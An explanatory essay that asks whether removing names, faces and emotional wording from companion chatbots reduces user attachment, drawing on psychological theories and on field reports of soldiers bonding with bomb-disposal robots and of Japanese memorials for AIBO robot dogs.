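# Does removing humanlike cues from AI interfaces reduce user attachment?

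## Humanlike cues, attachment, and what theory predicts

Humanlike cues are features of a product that suggest a person, such as a face, a voice, a name, the word "I" or talk of feelings. Most chatbots have several of them, and so do many toys and robots. Some users form emotional bonds with these products, and regulators, developers and researchers worry about the effects of strong bonds. They often propose the same remedy, de-anthropomorphised design, which means removing or weakening humanlike cues in the hope that users will depend on the product less.

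A hypothetical company makes a companion product, meaning an AI app, toy or robot sold for company, friendship or romance. Its chatbot is called Mia, has a drawn face, and greets a returning user with "I feel so much better now you're here." The safety team wants to delete the name, swap the face for a plain icon and change the greeting to "Welcome back," and expects these changes to make users less attached. Everything else would stay the same, so the chatbot would still reply within seconds at three in the morning and still have on file that the user's father is ill and that the user has told nobody else. The team may be right, but its changes affect only some of the things that could cause attachment, and researchers disagree about which of those things do cause it.

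In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) advise designers to avoid unnecessary wording that implies a human identity, felt emotions or personal opinions, and to consider how names, backstories and simulated empathy work together. They concede that interface design alone cannot remove the risk of misplaced attachment. Few of the studies they reviewed directly varied humanlike framing, so its causal effect is hard to estimate. By contrast, Xiao, Ng and colleagues (2025) argue in *Humanizing Machines* that researchers have focused too much on the risks, and that designers should adjust how humanlike a product is to suit its purpose.

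### Sorting the cues

The word "humanlike" covers several kinds of features that a designer can change separately. Appearance covers faces, bodies and avatars, and the scale used by Xiao and colleagues runs from two dots for eyes to Geminoid-F, Hiroshi Ishiguro's highly realistic android. Voice covers speech and its intonation. Identity covers a name, a gender, a backstory and a persona that stays the same over time. Wording covers the use of "I", hedges like "maybe", politeness and claims of emotion. Relationship-seeking behaviour is what a chatbot does to build a bond, such as disclosing things about itself, showing personal interest or claiming to care.

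These layers can be separated in practice. An editor could remove every "I" from Mia's messages and leave "How did the interview go? You were so nervous on Sunday." That line is still relationship-seeking, even though it contains no first-person pronoun and states none of Mia's own feelings.

Small changes in wording don't have dependable effects either. Freire and colleagues describe an experiment by Araujo in which people found a chatbot more humanlike when it had a human name, informal language and a conversational manner, but Araujo changed all of these together, so their separate effects are unknown. Cohn and colleagues tested a single change, replacing "the system" with "I", and found no overall rise in anthropomorphism. *Anthropomorphic Behaviors of AI* (2026) proposes a taxonomy of humanlike outputs that could help future experimenters vary one thing at a time. Broader qualities may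 matter more than any phrase. *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions* (2026) found that a chatbot's warmth and competence commonly had larger effects on users' perceptions than its empathy did. Reducing competence is not a practical way to make a chatbot seem less human, since companies won't make their products less useful for that purpose.

Other features of Mia don't suggest a person. It is always available, unlike a friend. It responds at once to whatever the user types, and it keeps a memory of earlier conversations. Some products, especially virtual pets, also require care, and they run down or appear to suffer when the owner neglects them. Any of these features might keep a user attached, and a redesign that removes only humanlike cues leaves them all in place.

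The line between responsiveness and humanlike cues is debatable. Xiao and colleagues count contingent replies, which depend on what the user has just said, among the behavioural cues of humanness. But dogs and lifts also respond contingently, and a system without contingent replies would not be a chatbot. Separating responsiveness from humanlike cues lets researchers ask whether it can sustain a bond by itself.

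### What designers build and what users see

Anthropomorphism is the user's attribution of human qualities to something that is not human, whether or not the design invites it. Researchers have often used the same word for the design itself. Axelsson and Shevlin (2026), in *Disambiguating Anthropomorphism and Anthropomimesis in Human-Robot Interaction*, cite a review of 57 studies that found seven different definitions. They reserve "anthropomorphism" for what users perceive and call the designer's contribution "anthropomimesis". They hold the designer responsible when attributions follow directly from an aggressively humanlike design. When the attributions come from the user's own habits of mind, the user bears more of the responsibility, except for children and people with cognitive impairments, whom the designer should have considered. The distinction also matters for remedies, because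 a company can remove the humanlike features it built but not its users' tendency to anthropomorphize.

Phillips and de Visser (2026), in *Humanlikeness as design, anthropomorphism as inference*, distinguish four cases by whether a machine is designed to be humanlike and whether users attribute human traits to it. When users attribute human traits to a machine that wasn't designed to be humanlike, Phillips and de Visser call this "emergent anthropomorphism". De-anthropomorphised design relies on this not happening.

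Even if removing humanlike cues leads people to see a machine as non-human, they might still become attached to it. Phillips and de Visser cite Sony's robot dog Aibo as a machine that people correctly see as non-human, and users tend to treat it as an animal. Owners of the earlier AIBO have held memorials for their robots.

Critics also object to humanlike language *about* AI, in newspapers and company brochures. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) compared how people's views shifted after they read descriptions of AI systems with and without such language. The wording made no meaningful difference, but most of the results for language models were inconclusive, so they don't rule out an effect. Either way, how people respond to "the model thinks" in a newspaper is weak evidence of how Mia responds to "I think" on her screen.

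### Attachment, reliance and emotional dependence

Attachment is an emotional bond with a particular machine. An attached person seeks the machine out, sees it as irreplaceable and is distressed to lose it. Researchers often measure attachment through separation distress, the sadness a user reports when contact with the machine ends. This measure is convenient but incomplete, because a person can be briefly sad about losing something they later find easy to replace.

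Reliance means turning to the machine for advice or help with problems, whether or not the user feels affection for it. Emotional dependence means needing the machine to manage one's feelings, to the point that using it is hard to give up or crowds out other support. More generally, crowding out means that time with the machine replaces time with people or other healthy activities.

A person can have one of these without the others. Someone who checks every email with a general-purpose chatbot (an assistant such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini that isn't sold as a companion) relies on it heavily but might readily switch to a better one. A widower who says goodnight to a robot cat is attached to it, and the attachment may do him no harm.

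This difference shows in how people write about losing a chatbot. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026) describes posts full of grief and heartbreak, whose writers tended to use a personal name such as "Sarah" instead of "ChatGPT". Other posts complained about functionality and consistency. The personal names matter for Mia's safety team because users who want a name for a chatbot can choose one themselves, even if the company removes the name it supplied.

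Attachment and reliance may even move in opposite directions. In a preregistered study that Freire and colleagues describe, Colombatto, Birch and Fleming found that people who credited ChatGPT with more knowledge, memory and reasoning were more likely to take its advice. People who credited it with feelings were, if anything, slightly less likely to. These are correlations, but if the link is causal, replacing "I feel" with impersonal prose could leave users less attached to the chatbot and more likely to follow its advice.

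### Reduction, no effect, relocation

A redesign like Mia's may reduce attachment, leave it unchanged, or relocate it to another feature, product or form.

To show that removing humanlike cues reduces attachment, researchers need to find that people seek the machine out less, find it easier to replace or suffer less at its loss. Freire and colleagues say that every remedy in their review should be judged by whether it lessens the harm it was meant to lessen, which lower ratings of human-likeness do not show. Researchers also need a comparison group who kept the old version, because enthusiasm for new technology fades by itself. Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, mentions a study in which people talked to a chatbot for three weeks and rated it less likable and less intimate with each conversation. If the chatbot's makers had removed its avatar halfway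 through, they could easily have attributed the decline to the redesign.

The claim that removing humanlike cues has no effect on attachment also needs evidence. A small study may miss a real difference, so the evidence has to come from studies large enough to detect a change that matters.

Relocation is the hardest outcome to detect because it looks like success to the company. In an invented example, 100 of Mia's users are attached to it before the redesign. A survey afterwards finds 60, and the company announces a 40% reduction. But 25 of the other 40 have moved to a rival app that still has a face and a name. Another 5 no longer feel much for Mia but now consult it before every decision. Only the remaining 10 have a weaker bond with nothing taking its place, a reduction of 10%. The survey could be even more misleading if it reached only people still using Mia, since those who left for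 the rival may well have been the most attached.

Attachment can also shift from one part of the product to another. After Mia's face is removed, a user may become attached to the archive of old conversations instead. A survey limited to the avatar would miss this new attachment, even though the user has stayed and total attachment is unchanged.

### Two old examples of minds seen in very little

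In 1944 the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people a short animation of moving geometric figures, such as triangles and circles. As Freire and colleagues recount, viewers saw a social scene, with pursuit, conflict, fear and escape. Movement was enough to create this impression, even though the figures had no faces, voices or names.

Joseph Weizenbaum's 1966 chatbot ELIZA picked out keywords in what users typed and imitated a therapist's replies. Users read understanding and empathy into it, a tendency researchers still call the ELIZA effect. Axelsson and Shevlin use ELIZA as their example of a "weak" imitation of a person, one that is humanlike only on the surface.

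Both examples are evidence against the idea that a machine needs elaborate humanlike cues before people will see a mind in it. They are much weaker evidence about attachment, because someone can think a triangle is frightened without missing it when the film ends. ELIZA also had some humanlike cues, since it wrote in English, took turns and played a role that people normally fill. The philosophers Cappelen and Dever, whom Freire and colleagues cite, argue that the impression of talking to someone quickly disappears with ELIZA and persists with modern language models. If they are right, simple cues can create a brief impression of a mind, but a lasting one needs something more, and the main theories differ over what that is.

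### Computers as social actors

In the 1990s Clifford Nass, Byron Reeves and their colleagues argued that people unintentionally apply the social rules they use with one another to computers, even though they don't believe the computer is a person. This theory is called computers as social actors, or CASA. For most of human history, only living things, and mostly other humans, behaved in richly social ways. According to the theory, people therefore evolved quick, automatic responses to social behaviour, and computers that send similar signals trigger them. Reeves and Nass made the claim without exceptions: "*All* people automatically and unconsciously respond socially and naturally to media."

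The best-known experiment concerned politeness. Students studied twenty facts about American culture on a computer and took a test on them. The computer then displayed an assessment of their answers and praise for its own teaching. Some students rated the computer's performance on that same machine, and others did so on an identical machine in another room. People tend to be kinder about someone when that person is the one asking for their opinion, and the students treated the computer the same way. Those who used the same machine averaged 5.6 on the index of positive ratings, compared with 4.5 for those who used the other one.

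The experimenters had already left out most of the humanlike cues that Mia's safety team is considering removing. Their computer called itself "this computer" and never "I". It had no voice or pictures of people, and it used no language that suggested a self or emotions. It still displayed text, gave feedback on the student's answers and had the role of a tutor. If that was enough to make students polite, removing an avatar and "I feel" will leave much of the social response in place.

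The original study had only ten students in each group, though, and its result did not replicate. Heyselaar followed the same procedure with 132 people in the Netherlands and found an average score of 5.7 on both machines. She argues that people respond this way only to technology that is still new to them, which desktop computers no longer are. She also suggests that people may now assume all computers share data, so her participants may have been polite in both rooms. Both averages are close to the polite group's score from 1994, which fits this second explanation, but comparing raw scores across countries and decades provides only weak evidence.

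The failed replication used a desktop quiz. Chatbots are newer and far more fluent, and *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* gives both as reasons to expect CASA to hold for them, but that expectation still needs to be tested. If it is right, removing cues should weaken the bond somewhat, but language and quick replies should sustain the rest. The theory also suggests that non-human reminders, messages that tell users once or repeatedly that they are talking to an AI, will do little to reduce attachment, because a response that never depended on mistaking the machine for a person should persist after a reminder. However, *High- versus low-anthropomorphic-cue packages and health-information trust* notes that disclosure may change how people interpret the cues, even though it leaves them in place. New York already requires these reminders at least every three hours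 of continuing use for the companion chatbots its law covers.

### Loneliness and the wish to predict

CASA attributes people's social responses to cues in the machine, whereas two of the three factors that Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo (2007) propose in *On seeing human* are in the person. *Older adults’ social responses to AI virtual humans in digital kinship contexts* describes all three. "Elicited agent knowledge" is what people know about humans, and humanlike looks, behaviour or speech are cues that bring it to mind more easily. "Effectance motivation" is the wish to understand, predict and control a thing, which leads people to explain puzzling behaviour by intentions. "Sociality motivation" is the need for connection, which makes people with too little company more likely to find it in objects.

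Deleting Mia's name and face changes the first factor but not the user's loneliness. How much that matters depends on how the factors combine, which the usual statements of the theory don't specify. If their effects add, the redesign reduces everyone's tendency to see the AI as a person by the same amount, and lonely users still have the strongest tendency. If lonely people need less evidence to see the AI as a person, the redesign has the least effect on them, even though they are the people it is mainly meant to protect. If loneliness makes people more alert to cues, the redesign has the most effect on them. An average effect across all users could fit any of these three possibilities.

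People want to predict how a machine will behave, so a redesign that makes it less predictable could backfire. Waytz, Morewedge and colleagues (2010) reported in *Making sense by making sentient* that unpredictability increases anthropomorphism. If a terse machine doesn't explain itself as a chattier one would, users may wonder what it is thinking. Helping users understand the machine may not reduce attachment either. Freire and colleagues describe week-long workshops in which students learned to program Amazon's assistant Alexa. Afterwards, the students thought Alexa was more intelligent and felt closer to it, and they did not find it significantly less humanlike.

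Three-factor theory explains anthropomorphism, so using it to predict attachment requires assuming that anthropomorphism leads to attachment. Hu and colleagues, cited by Freire and colleagues, found that users who saw a companion AI as more humanlike were more attached to it, as were users who found it more personalised. These associations cannot show whether seeing an AI as humanlike makes people attached to it or whether attachment makes them see it as humanlike.

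### Social without seeming human

People can love a dog without thinking it is human. Johanna Seibt and colleagues made a similar point about robots in 2020. They argued that when people treat a machine socially, they sometimes perceive nonhuman social capacities that it really has, rather than imagining human qualities in it. They called this sociomorphing. For example, a robot that turns towards whoever is speaking does something social, regardless of what, if anything, is going on inside it.

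If that is how people bond with machines, de-anthropomorphised design removes the wrong features. Without a face, Mia still takes turns, answers what the user said and picks up where they left off. The theory might also explain bonds with machines that don't look human, such as soldiers' bonds with bomb-disposal robots.

Sociomorphing can explain too much. Any social response to a plain machine can be labeled sociomorphing after the fact, just as a supporter of CASA can always find some leftover cue. To test the idea, researchers have to specify the capacity in advance and vary it separately from the humanlike features. It would be telling if a redesign sharply lowered ratings of human likeness but did not change attachment.

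### Bonds built by what the user does

The theories so far concern how a machine strikes people. Bonds also grow out of what people do with it over weeks and months.

People can become attached to something by caring for it. Freire and colleagues describe an analysis by Laestadius and colleagues of 582 mental-health-related Reddit posts about Replika, a companion app. Some users treated the chatbot as though it had needs they were obliged to meet, occasionally ahead of their own. To prevent this kind of attachment, a design change would have to remove the apparent needs. Removing a humanlike face would not necessarily do that, since even a faceless toy can seem to need care.

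Removing cues could also change how much people confide, but the direction is hard to predict. People tell more to a listener who seems to respond in kind, so they should confide less in a colder Mia. But they also tell more when they expect less judgement, and they may expect less of it from a machine that seems less like a person.

As users confide in a chatbot, they build up a shared history with it. In *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026) analysed 17,053 quotations from Reddit posts about companion chatbots that a classifier had judged relevant to teenagers. They trace the feeling of a mutual relationship to three things: replies that fit what the user said, continuity between conversations, and the sense of talking to a recognisable someone. Mia's redesign targets the third and leaves the first two unchanged. Knowing that the chatbot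 was artificial did not prevent guilt, grief or distress among these users. People who post about such troubles are not typical users, so the study shows that this can happen but not how often.

Because users build a shared history with a chatbot, it also matters when a company removes the humanlike cues. A new customer who starts with a plain chatbot has nothing to miss, but someone who has talked to a humanlike one every night for a year may grieve the loss of a particular companion when an update removes the cues. That grief would show that the user was attached before the change. Complaints from the first week can't show whether the user is less attached six months later.

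These accounts can all be partly true at once, and a real product probably draws on several. They part company over what should happen when the name, the avatar and the "I feel" go and everything else stays:

| Account of the bond | Prediction when those cues go | Finding that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Computers as social actors | Attachment weakens somewhat; language and quick replies sustain the rest; reminders do little | Reminders alone sharply reduce attachment |
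| Three-factor theory | Anthropomorphism falls, but lonely users and puzzled users still see more of a person in the machine | Loneliness and unpredictability make no difference once the cues are gone |
| Sociomorphing | Ratings of human likeness fall and attachment stays | Attachment falls in step with those ratings while the machine's social capacities stay the same |
| Caregiving | Attachment stays as long as the machine seems to need looking after | Removing the apparent needs leaves the bond as strong as before |
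| Self-disclosure and shared history | Attachment stays as long as the confidences and the memory do | Wiping the memory matters less to users than losing the name and face |

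## Field reports on bomb-disposal robots and robot vacuums

American soldiers who served in Iraq and Afghanistan have described naming their bomb-disposal robots, promoting them and grieving for them. These reports bear on Mia's redesign because the robots never had most of the cues that the safety team wants to remove.

### The machines

An explosive ordnance disposal (EOD) team sends a robot to inspect or disarm a bomb so that nobody has to walk up to it. *Robotic technology lowers military risks* (2006) describes one common model, iRobot's PackBot, as looking like a toy tank with a two-metre arm. In *Requiem for a War Robot* (2022), the anthropologist Roberto González likens another, the 30-pound MARCbot, to a film-camera dolly crossed with a toy truck. A soldier steers the robot by radio from a safe distance and sees through its cameras. The robot has no face or voice and can't return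 a greeting.

The robots still had a few features that could suggest a living thing. They moved, had an arm, and did a job that people used to do. The Army also presented them to recruits as comrades. Julie Carpenter's *The Quiet Professional* (2013) describes a 2010 recruiting video in which a sergeant introduced a TALON, another common model, as the fourth member of a three-man team. A colleague called it "mini-Dean", after the soldier who drove it.

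### What the operators told Carpenter

Carpenter wrote the study as her doctoral dissertation at the University of Washington. She interviewed 23 American EOD personnel, 22 men and one woman, aged 22 to 49. In 2011 she looked for participants through Facebook, LinkedIn, emails to ordnance companies, and fliers in veterans' hospitals and near bases. Referrals from other participants worked best. Her advertisements mentioned training and teamwork with robots but not feelings about them, so they probably didn't attract mainly people who were fond of their robots.

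Participants received $35 for a session of about an hour. They completed a questionnaire about their background, and then Carpenter asked twelve prepared questions about their careers, training and experience with robots, following up on answers that interested her. She asked everyone to define a robot at the start and again at the end. In the follow-ups, she asked about naming robots, losing them, and whether a threat to the robot had ever influenced a decision.

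All 23 defined a robot as a tool, a device, a machine or something mechanical, but many also talked about particular robots as they might about a pet or a person. An Army sergeant whom Carpenter calls Brady gave his TALON a woman's name and coaxed it with "C'mon honey" while it took explosives apart. Wade, of the National Guard, gave his a dog's name and looked after it as carefully as he did his teammates. Connor had named every robot he worked with. His team slept in their truck five or six nights a week with the robot in the aisle, and the most junior soldier named it Danielle so that he would "have a woman to cuddle with at night". Connor said the names were mainly a joke to keep up morale. The robots' names in the dissertation are pseudonyms. Carpenter told Arthur Holland Michel, in *The Professor of Robot Love*, that EOD is a small field and a robot's real name might have identified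 its operator.

Other operators never named their robots. Jed, a Navy senior chief, had served with a younger team where some men named theirs and an older team where the idea never came up. He attributed the difference to the people in the teams.

When a bomb destroyed a robot, operators often felt angry first, because they had lost a valuable tool and someone might now have to approach the next bomb in person. One operator, Jed, also felt a little melancholy, along with relief that the bomb had hit the robot and not a person. He ended his account with "Poor little fella." Ben, from the Air Force, described a sense of loss far weaker than he would feel if a friend were wounded. After one of his friends lost a robot, a sign appeared at the base with the friend's name and the words "Why did you kill me? Why?" Aaron, an Army sergeant, said the most common strong feelings about working robots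 were anger and frustration, because the machines lost radio contact and sometimes spun in circles for no apparent reason.

Carpenter found three ways of describing an emotional connection to a robot: as an extension of the operator, as a mascot or animal, and as a humanlike companion. David, a soldier, said his robot was an extension of his hands. Simon, a Marine, said people could tell who was driving a robot from how it worked. Operators can form this first kind of bond without seeing the robot as a person. Carpenter cites research by Groom and colleagues (2009) suggesting that people extend themselves more readily into less humanlike robots. If so, making a robot plainer could change the kind of bond its operator forms instead of weakening it, which would be a case of relocation.

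These accounts fit sociomorphing less well than one might expect, because a bomb-disposal robot has hardly any social capacities to respond to and its operator controls most of what it does. Teammates who only watch may get the impression that it acts by itself. Jed said the robot moved "on its own or seemingly on its own", and that this set it apart from a hammer or a wrench.

Carpenter calls the tension in these interviews the Robot Accommodation Dilemma. Operators have to know the robot's limits and treat it as equipment, but they have no settled way to behave towards a tool that moves, does a person's job and protects them from bombs. They had clear expectations of one another about trust and communication, but they switched between treating a robot as a tool, a part of themselves and a pet, sometimes within a single answer. Nass and his colleagues thought that people's social responses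 to computers were automatic, whereas Carpenter's operators seemed to be aware of their social responses to robots and to find them funny.

The operators denied that their feelings affected whether they sent a robot into danger. Rashad, from the Army, said the reason for using robots was that "they're expendable". Brady used endearments for his robot but didn't expect to miss any particular one, since his unit had spares, although losing one after four months would mean learning the quirks of another.

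The technicians' denials are weak evidence about what they did, because Carpenter didn't observe any missions and a bomb technician has good reason not to admit to putting a robot's safety ahead of a colleague's. But she also has no evidence that the denials were false. *Emotional attachment to robots could affect outcome on battlefield*, the university's press release by Doree Armstrong, quotes her warning that emotional attachment "will affect your decision-making". She was warning about future robots that look more like people or animals, and had not found this effect in her interviews.

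### Where the funerals and medals come from

Journalists have often mixed Carpenter's interviews with stories from elsewhere. In her dissertation's findings, no operator describes holding a funeral for a robot or giving one a medal. Carpenter mentions funerals in the press release, where she says that operators who had lost a robot would add "poor little guy" or say "they had a funeral for it". Some participants may well have told her this, but she doesn't say how many or what the funerals involved.

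The account of the 21-gun salute comes from a Reddit comment. Schroeder reported in the Daily Dot that soldiers began discussing their own robots online after PBS NewsHour covered Carpenter's study in September 2013. University of Washington Magazine printed one of their comments, in which an anonymous commenter wrote that infantrymen at Taji, a base in Iraq, lost a MARCbot and gave it a Purple Heart, a Bronze Star and a full burial detail with the salute. The commenter didn't mention attending the ceremony, and added that some people "got upset about it".

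Writers then linked the story to Carpenter's research. The Christian Science Monitor's *For a fallen robot, a 21-gun salute* opened with the medals and salutes, then went straight to her interviews. Holland Michel, introducing an interview with her, said her study showed that soldiers "even fall in love with their robots" and hold funerals for them. In the interview, Carpenter called the operators' emotions "very normal".

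González opens his 2022 essay with the funeral, describing mourners around a grave, a bugler playing "Taps", a temperature of 114 degrees and a robot named Boomer, but he gives no source for any of this. He dates the medals to 2013, the year of the Reddit comment, although almost all American troops had left Iraq by the end of 2011. The ceremony may have happened, but the only evidence for it is still one anonymous comment.

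The stories about medals and promotions have a better source, Joel Garreau's May 2007 report in the *Washington Post*. The E-Sylum's *Will a Robot Earn a Purple Heart?* (2007) reprinted the relevant passage. Sergeant Michael Maxson told Garreau that soldiers in his company had promoted a TALON to staff sergeant and given it three "purple hearts". Sergeant Orlando Nieves's team had a robot called Frankenstein, built from parts of other robots. They made it a private first class and gave it an EOD badge, and Nieves said, "He did feel like family."

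Maxson and Nieves gave their names and were talking about their own units, so their accounts carry more weight than the Reddit comment. But these awards were unofficial, and Armed Forces Journal's *Robots on the battlefield* (2007) described the promotions as honorary. The magazine Strange Horizons retold the story with soldiers who had "nominated" their robots for medals, which sounds much more official. Before Carpenter began recruiting, Macmillan (2010) wrote in the *Tufts Journal* that units sent many wrecked robots home draped in American flags, with letters explaining how they had been destroyed.

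It is hard to tell from a ceremony what the people taking part felt. A mock funeral can be a joke, a way for a team to feel close, a way to mark that nobody died, or an expression of real sadness, and the same person may be both joking and sad. Owners of Sony's AIBO have held Buddhist rites for their robots, but AIBO was designed to look like a dog.

Garreau also described an Army colonel who stopped the test of a mine-clearing robot. The robot lost a leg with each mine it set off, and when it was dragging itself along on the one leg it had left, the colonel called the test inhumane. Nothing suggests that the colonel had any history with the robot, so the reaction is closer to the reluctance to strike or switch off a robot that experimenters have studied than to attachment. The robot also had lifelike cues, because its designer, Mark Tilden, had modelled it on a stick insect.

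### Scooby-Doo

One soldier does seem to have thought of his robot as irreplaceable. Ted Bogosh, a Marine master sergeant, ran a robot repair shop at Camp Victory, near Baghdad. *Robots Are a Soldier's Best Friend*, by Kelly Hills, quotes a passage from Garreau's article in which Bogosh remembers an EOD technician bringing in the remains of a PackBot named Scooby-Doo in a small box. The biggest piece was the robot's head, a few inches across, which contained the camera and had a record of its missions painted on the side. The technician was visibly upset and insisted on having Scooby-Doo back rather than getting a new robot.

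Colin Angle, iRobot's chief executive, had told the story at a technology conference a year earlier, and Reuters reported it in the NZ Herald. In his version, the robot had completed 35 missions, and a soldier begged the repair technicians to fix it "because he saved my life". Angle called the bond "very rational". He had a commercial reason to tell the story, since iRobot hoped to build a machine that would inspire similar feelings in civilians.

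Accounts differ in the details. eWeek's *iRobot Takes Military Bots for a Test Drive* (2012) shows photographs of the remains and reports that a bomb destroyed the robot on its 19th mission. The tally written inside the robot also adds up to 19 explosive devices. P. W. Singer photographed the remains at iRobot's offices for his book *Wired for War*, and his captions repeat that the technician wanted Scooby-Doo back. Another caption quotes a less sentimental commander: "When a robot dies, you don't have to write a letter to its mother." The photographs and the tally confirm that the robot existed and that its team counted its successes. The evidence for the technician's distress is mainly Bogosh's memory.

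Asking for a repair was less strange than it sounds, because the technicians at Camp Victory rebuilt damaged robots from the parts that survived (Trevino, 2007, *Saving Robots to Save Battlefield Lives*). The technician who asked may also have wanted to avoid learning a new robot's quirks, as Brady did, or he may have thought Scooby-Doo was lucky. Maxson's team always wanted Sgt. Talon as their main robot because nothing bad ever happened when it was working. Such motives can explain why a soldier would prefer an old robot to a new one, but they don't explain as well why he would be so upset, or why he would insist on a repair when so little was left to rebuild.

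Other PackBots presumably looked much like Scooby-Doo, so its appearance can't explain why the technician wanted this one back. Two stories that Marines told González also suggest that what a robot has done matters more than how it looks. In the first, a robot had survived so many bombs that its team drew tattoos on it with marker pens. When a bomb finally destroyed it, each member reportedly took home a tattooed piece. In the second, a robot kept driving itself into ditches next to suspected bombs. Its team found it obnoxious and eventually blew it up by deliberately driving it over a pressure plate.

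Both teams talked about their robot as if it had a personality, but only the first team was attached to its robot. The second robot's unpredictability may have led its team to anthropomorphize it more, as Waytz and colleagues would predict, but seems to have made them hate the robot. A company that reduced anthropomorphism might therefore remove some dislike as well as some affection.

### Robot vacuums

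iRobot also makes the Roomba, a vacuum cleaner that steers itself around the floor. Since owning one isn't dangerous, it provides a rough check on whether soldiers treat their robots this way only because of the danger. Carpenter reports that just over two-thirds of the participants in a study by Sung, Guo, Grinter and Christensen (2007) had named their Roomba, and that many called it "he" or "she". So people sometimes give a machine a name and a gender even when it has no face and has never saved anyone's life.

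This doesn't show that two-thirds of all Roomba owners name theirs, and a name is a poor measure of attachment. Carpenter notes that people also name cars, boats, rifles and tanks, and González mentions bus drivers in India and Guatemala who name their vehicles. A family could name its Roomba and happily replace it when it breaks. To find out whether owners are attached, researchers could offer them an identical new machine in exchange for the old one and see who refuses, though even a refusal wouldn't show emotional dependence.

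### Why "not necessary" doesn't mean "no effect"

The reports give good reason to think people can become attached to a machine whose designers gave it no face, voice, name or personality. Danger, teamwork and shared history all seem to contribute. Caring for the machine may also contribute, although its effect is hard to separate from that of danger. Wade kept his robot clean and charged partly because he might have to approach the next bomb himself if something happened to it.

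Soldiers also added humanlike cues of their own, including names, ranks, tattoos and pictures. Reason's *Do Androids Dream They Hear Electric Men and Monkeys in the Jungle* quotes Garreau's observation that soldiers commonly cut a picture of a woman out of a magazine and taped it to the robot's antenna. The reports therefore show that attachment doesn't require humanlike cues from the designer, but not whether it would have grown just as strong if the soldiers had added none.

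Removing humanlike cues could still reduce attachment, even though some people become attached to robots without them. Suppose that 20 out of 100 operators would become attached to a plain robot, and 50 would become attached to the same robot with a face and a voice. Choosing the plain robot would prevent 30 attachments, but interviews with the 20 attached operators would still produce the same kinds of stories about names and grief that Carpenter and Garreau heard.

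To measure this difference, researchers would have to give similar teams plain and humanlike robots for the same work over the same months. None of these reports includes such a comparison. Carpenter expected appearance to matter, so she worried about more lifelike designs. She also cites an experiment she worked on in which people praised highly humanlike robots more, and punished them less, than more machinelike ones.

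The reports can't show how common attachment was either. According to Singer, some 12,000 ground robots were in service in Iraq by the end of 2008. That many robots could produce a few memorable stories whether attachment was normal or very rare, and journalists had good reason to choose the memorable ones. Carpenter's 23 volunteers are too few to settle the question, and she warns against generalising from them to all EOD personnel.

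Mia's safety team should be especially careful in applying these findings, because a chatbot doesn't face a bomb in its user's place. If soldiers bonded with their robots mostly because the robots took that risk for them, a plain chatbot might inspire much less attachment than a plain robot. But some of Mia's users have a long history with it, as the soldiers had with their robots. The team should expect some of these users to stay attached, though it can't estimate how many from the field reports.

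## Robot dog memorials and virtual pets

When Sony's robot dog AIBO broke, some owners in Japan wanted a Buddhist priest to pray for it. AIBO and the virtual pets of the same years are relevant here because people became attached to them even though they did no practical work and didn't look human.

### After Sony stopped the repairs

Sony launched AIBO in June 1999 at 250,000 yen, more than $2,000, and sold the first 3,000 in twenty minutes. It had sold about 150,000 by 2006, when it was in financial trouble and ended production, and it kept repairing the robots until March 2014. *In Japan, robot dogs are for life* (Suzuki, 2015) describes Hideko Mori, a 70-year-old in Tokyo who had owned her AIBO for around eight years. "I never thought there was a limit to his life," she said. When it stopped moving in May 2014, she emailed a former Sony worker on the robot's behalf, asking whether it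 had to die because it couldn't walk. He put her in touch with A-Fun, a repair firm staffed by former Sony engineers, which got it working again in two months. Some ChatGPT users later faced a similar loss when OpenAI withdrew its GPT-4o model.

*Remembering AIBO* (Satō, 2016) reports that A-Fun had no AIBO parts or plans when it received its first repair request, and that the repair took four months. Sony no longer made the parts, so A-Fun had to take them from other AIBOs. It bought old ones at online auctions, and then owners began donating theirs. A-Fun's founder, Nobuyuki Norimatsu, called these "donor bodies" and didn't want to dismantle them without some sign of respect. In January 2015, the firm held its first memorial service at Kofukuji, a 450-year-old temple in Isumi, east of Tokyo.

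The service always comes before the dismantling. In *Fido funeral* (Suzuki, 2018), Norimatsu said the aim was to return the robots' souls to their owners, which leaves a machine whose parts A-Fun can use. Many robots arrive with letters describing their names and lives. One owner asked A-Fun to help other AIBOs and wrote, "Tears rose in my eyes when I decided to say goodbye."

Reports differ on how many robots were on the altar. For the first service, Satō gives 17 and a photo caption in Suzuki's 2015 article gives 19. For the service of April 2018, Suzuki gives 114, while the anthropologists White and Katsuno (2021), in *Toward an Affective Sense of Life*, give 109. The differences are small and might come from late arrivals, or from counting working robots that took part in the ceremony. Suzuki puts the total by then at about 800, or roughly one in 190 AIBOs sold. This ratio doesn't measure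 how many owners were attached, since Mori was attached and had hers repaired, and some donors may only have wanted to help or to free up space.

### What the memorials show

About fifty people came to the April 2018 service, which White attended, and employees of the repair firm A-Fun outnumbered the owners. National Geographic's *In Japan, a Buddhist Funeral Service for Robot Dogs* explains that the employees stand in for the families. Much of what visitors saw was therefore the company's staff paying respects on other people's behalf, so the service alone doesn't show that the owners thought their robots were alive and mourned them as they would a dog.

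The mood was both reverent and amused. A small humanoid robot recited the closing sutra in a high-pitched voice, assisted by two robot dogs. At earlier services the head priest, Bungen Oi, had laid pliers and circuit testers on the altar next to the usual offerings. He wrote his own prayer for the robots, which mentions cybernetics and Nobel's dynamite and ends by addressing "the spirit seemingly within the machine". White and Katsuno chose "seemingly" because the Japanese phrase leaves open whether there is a spirit. They argue that the people they met enjoyed this uncertainty. These people knew AIBO was artificial, treated it as alive, and felt no need to decide between the two.

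Japanese temples also hold memorials for objects that don't resemble pets, such as dolls and worn-out sewing needles. The needle rites go back at least to the Edo period, which began in 1603. Satō says these ceremonies let owners dispose of an object without lingering attachment. A robot's memorial is partly a customary way of parting with something its owner has had for years, so the ceremony by itself is weak evidence of an unusual bond. The letters are better evidence, because owners can follow the custom without writing down a robot's life story.

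White and Katsuno reject the popular idea that an ancient Japanese belief in spirits explains the attachment. Sony's engineers tried to give AIBO what they called a "sense of life", and Norimatsu believes publicity about the memorials helped persuade Sony to bring out a new model, spelled "aibo", in 2018. White and Katsuno's longest conversations were with priests and other enthusiasts, and they report little from owners who had given up a robot. They show that the ceremony was playful, but not whether the person who wrote about tears was being playful too.

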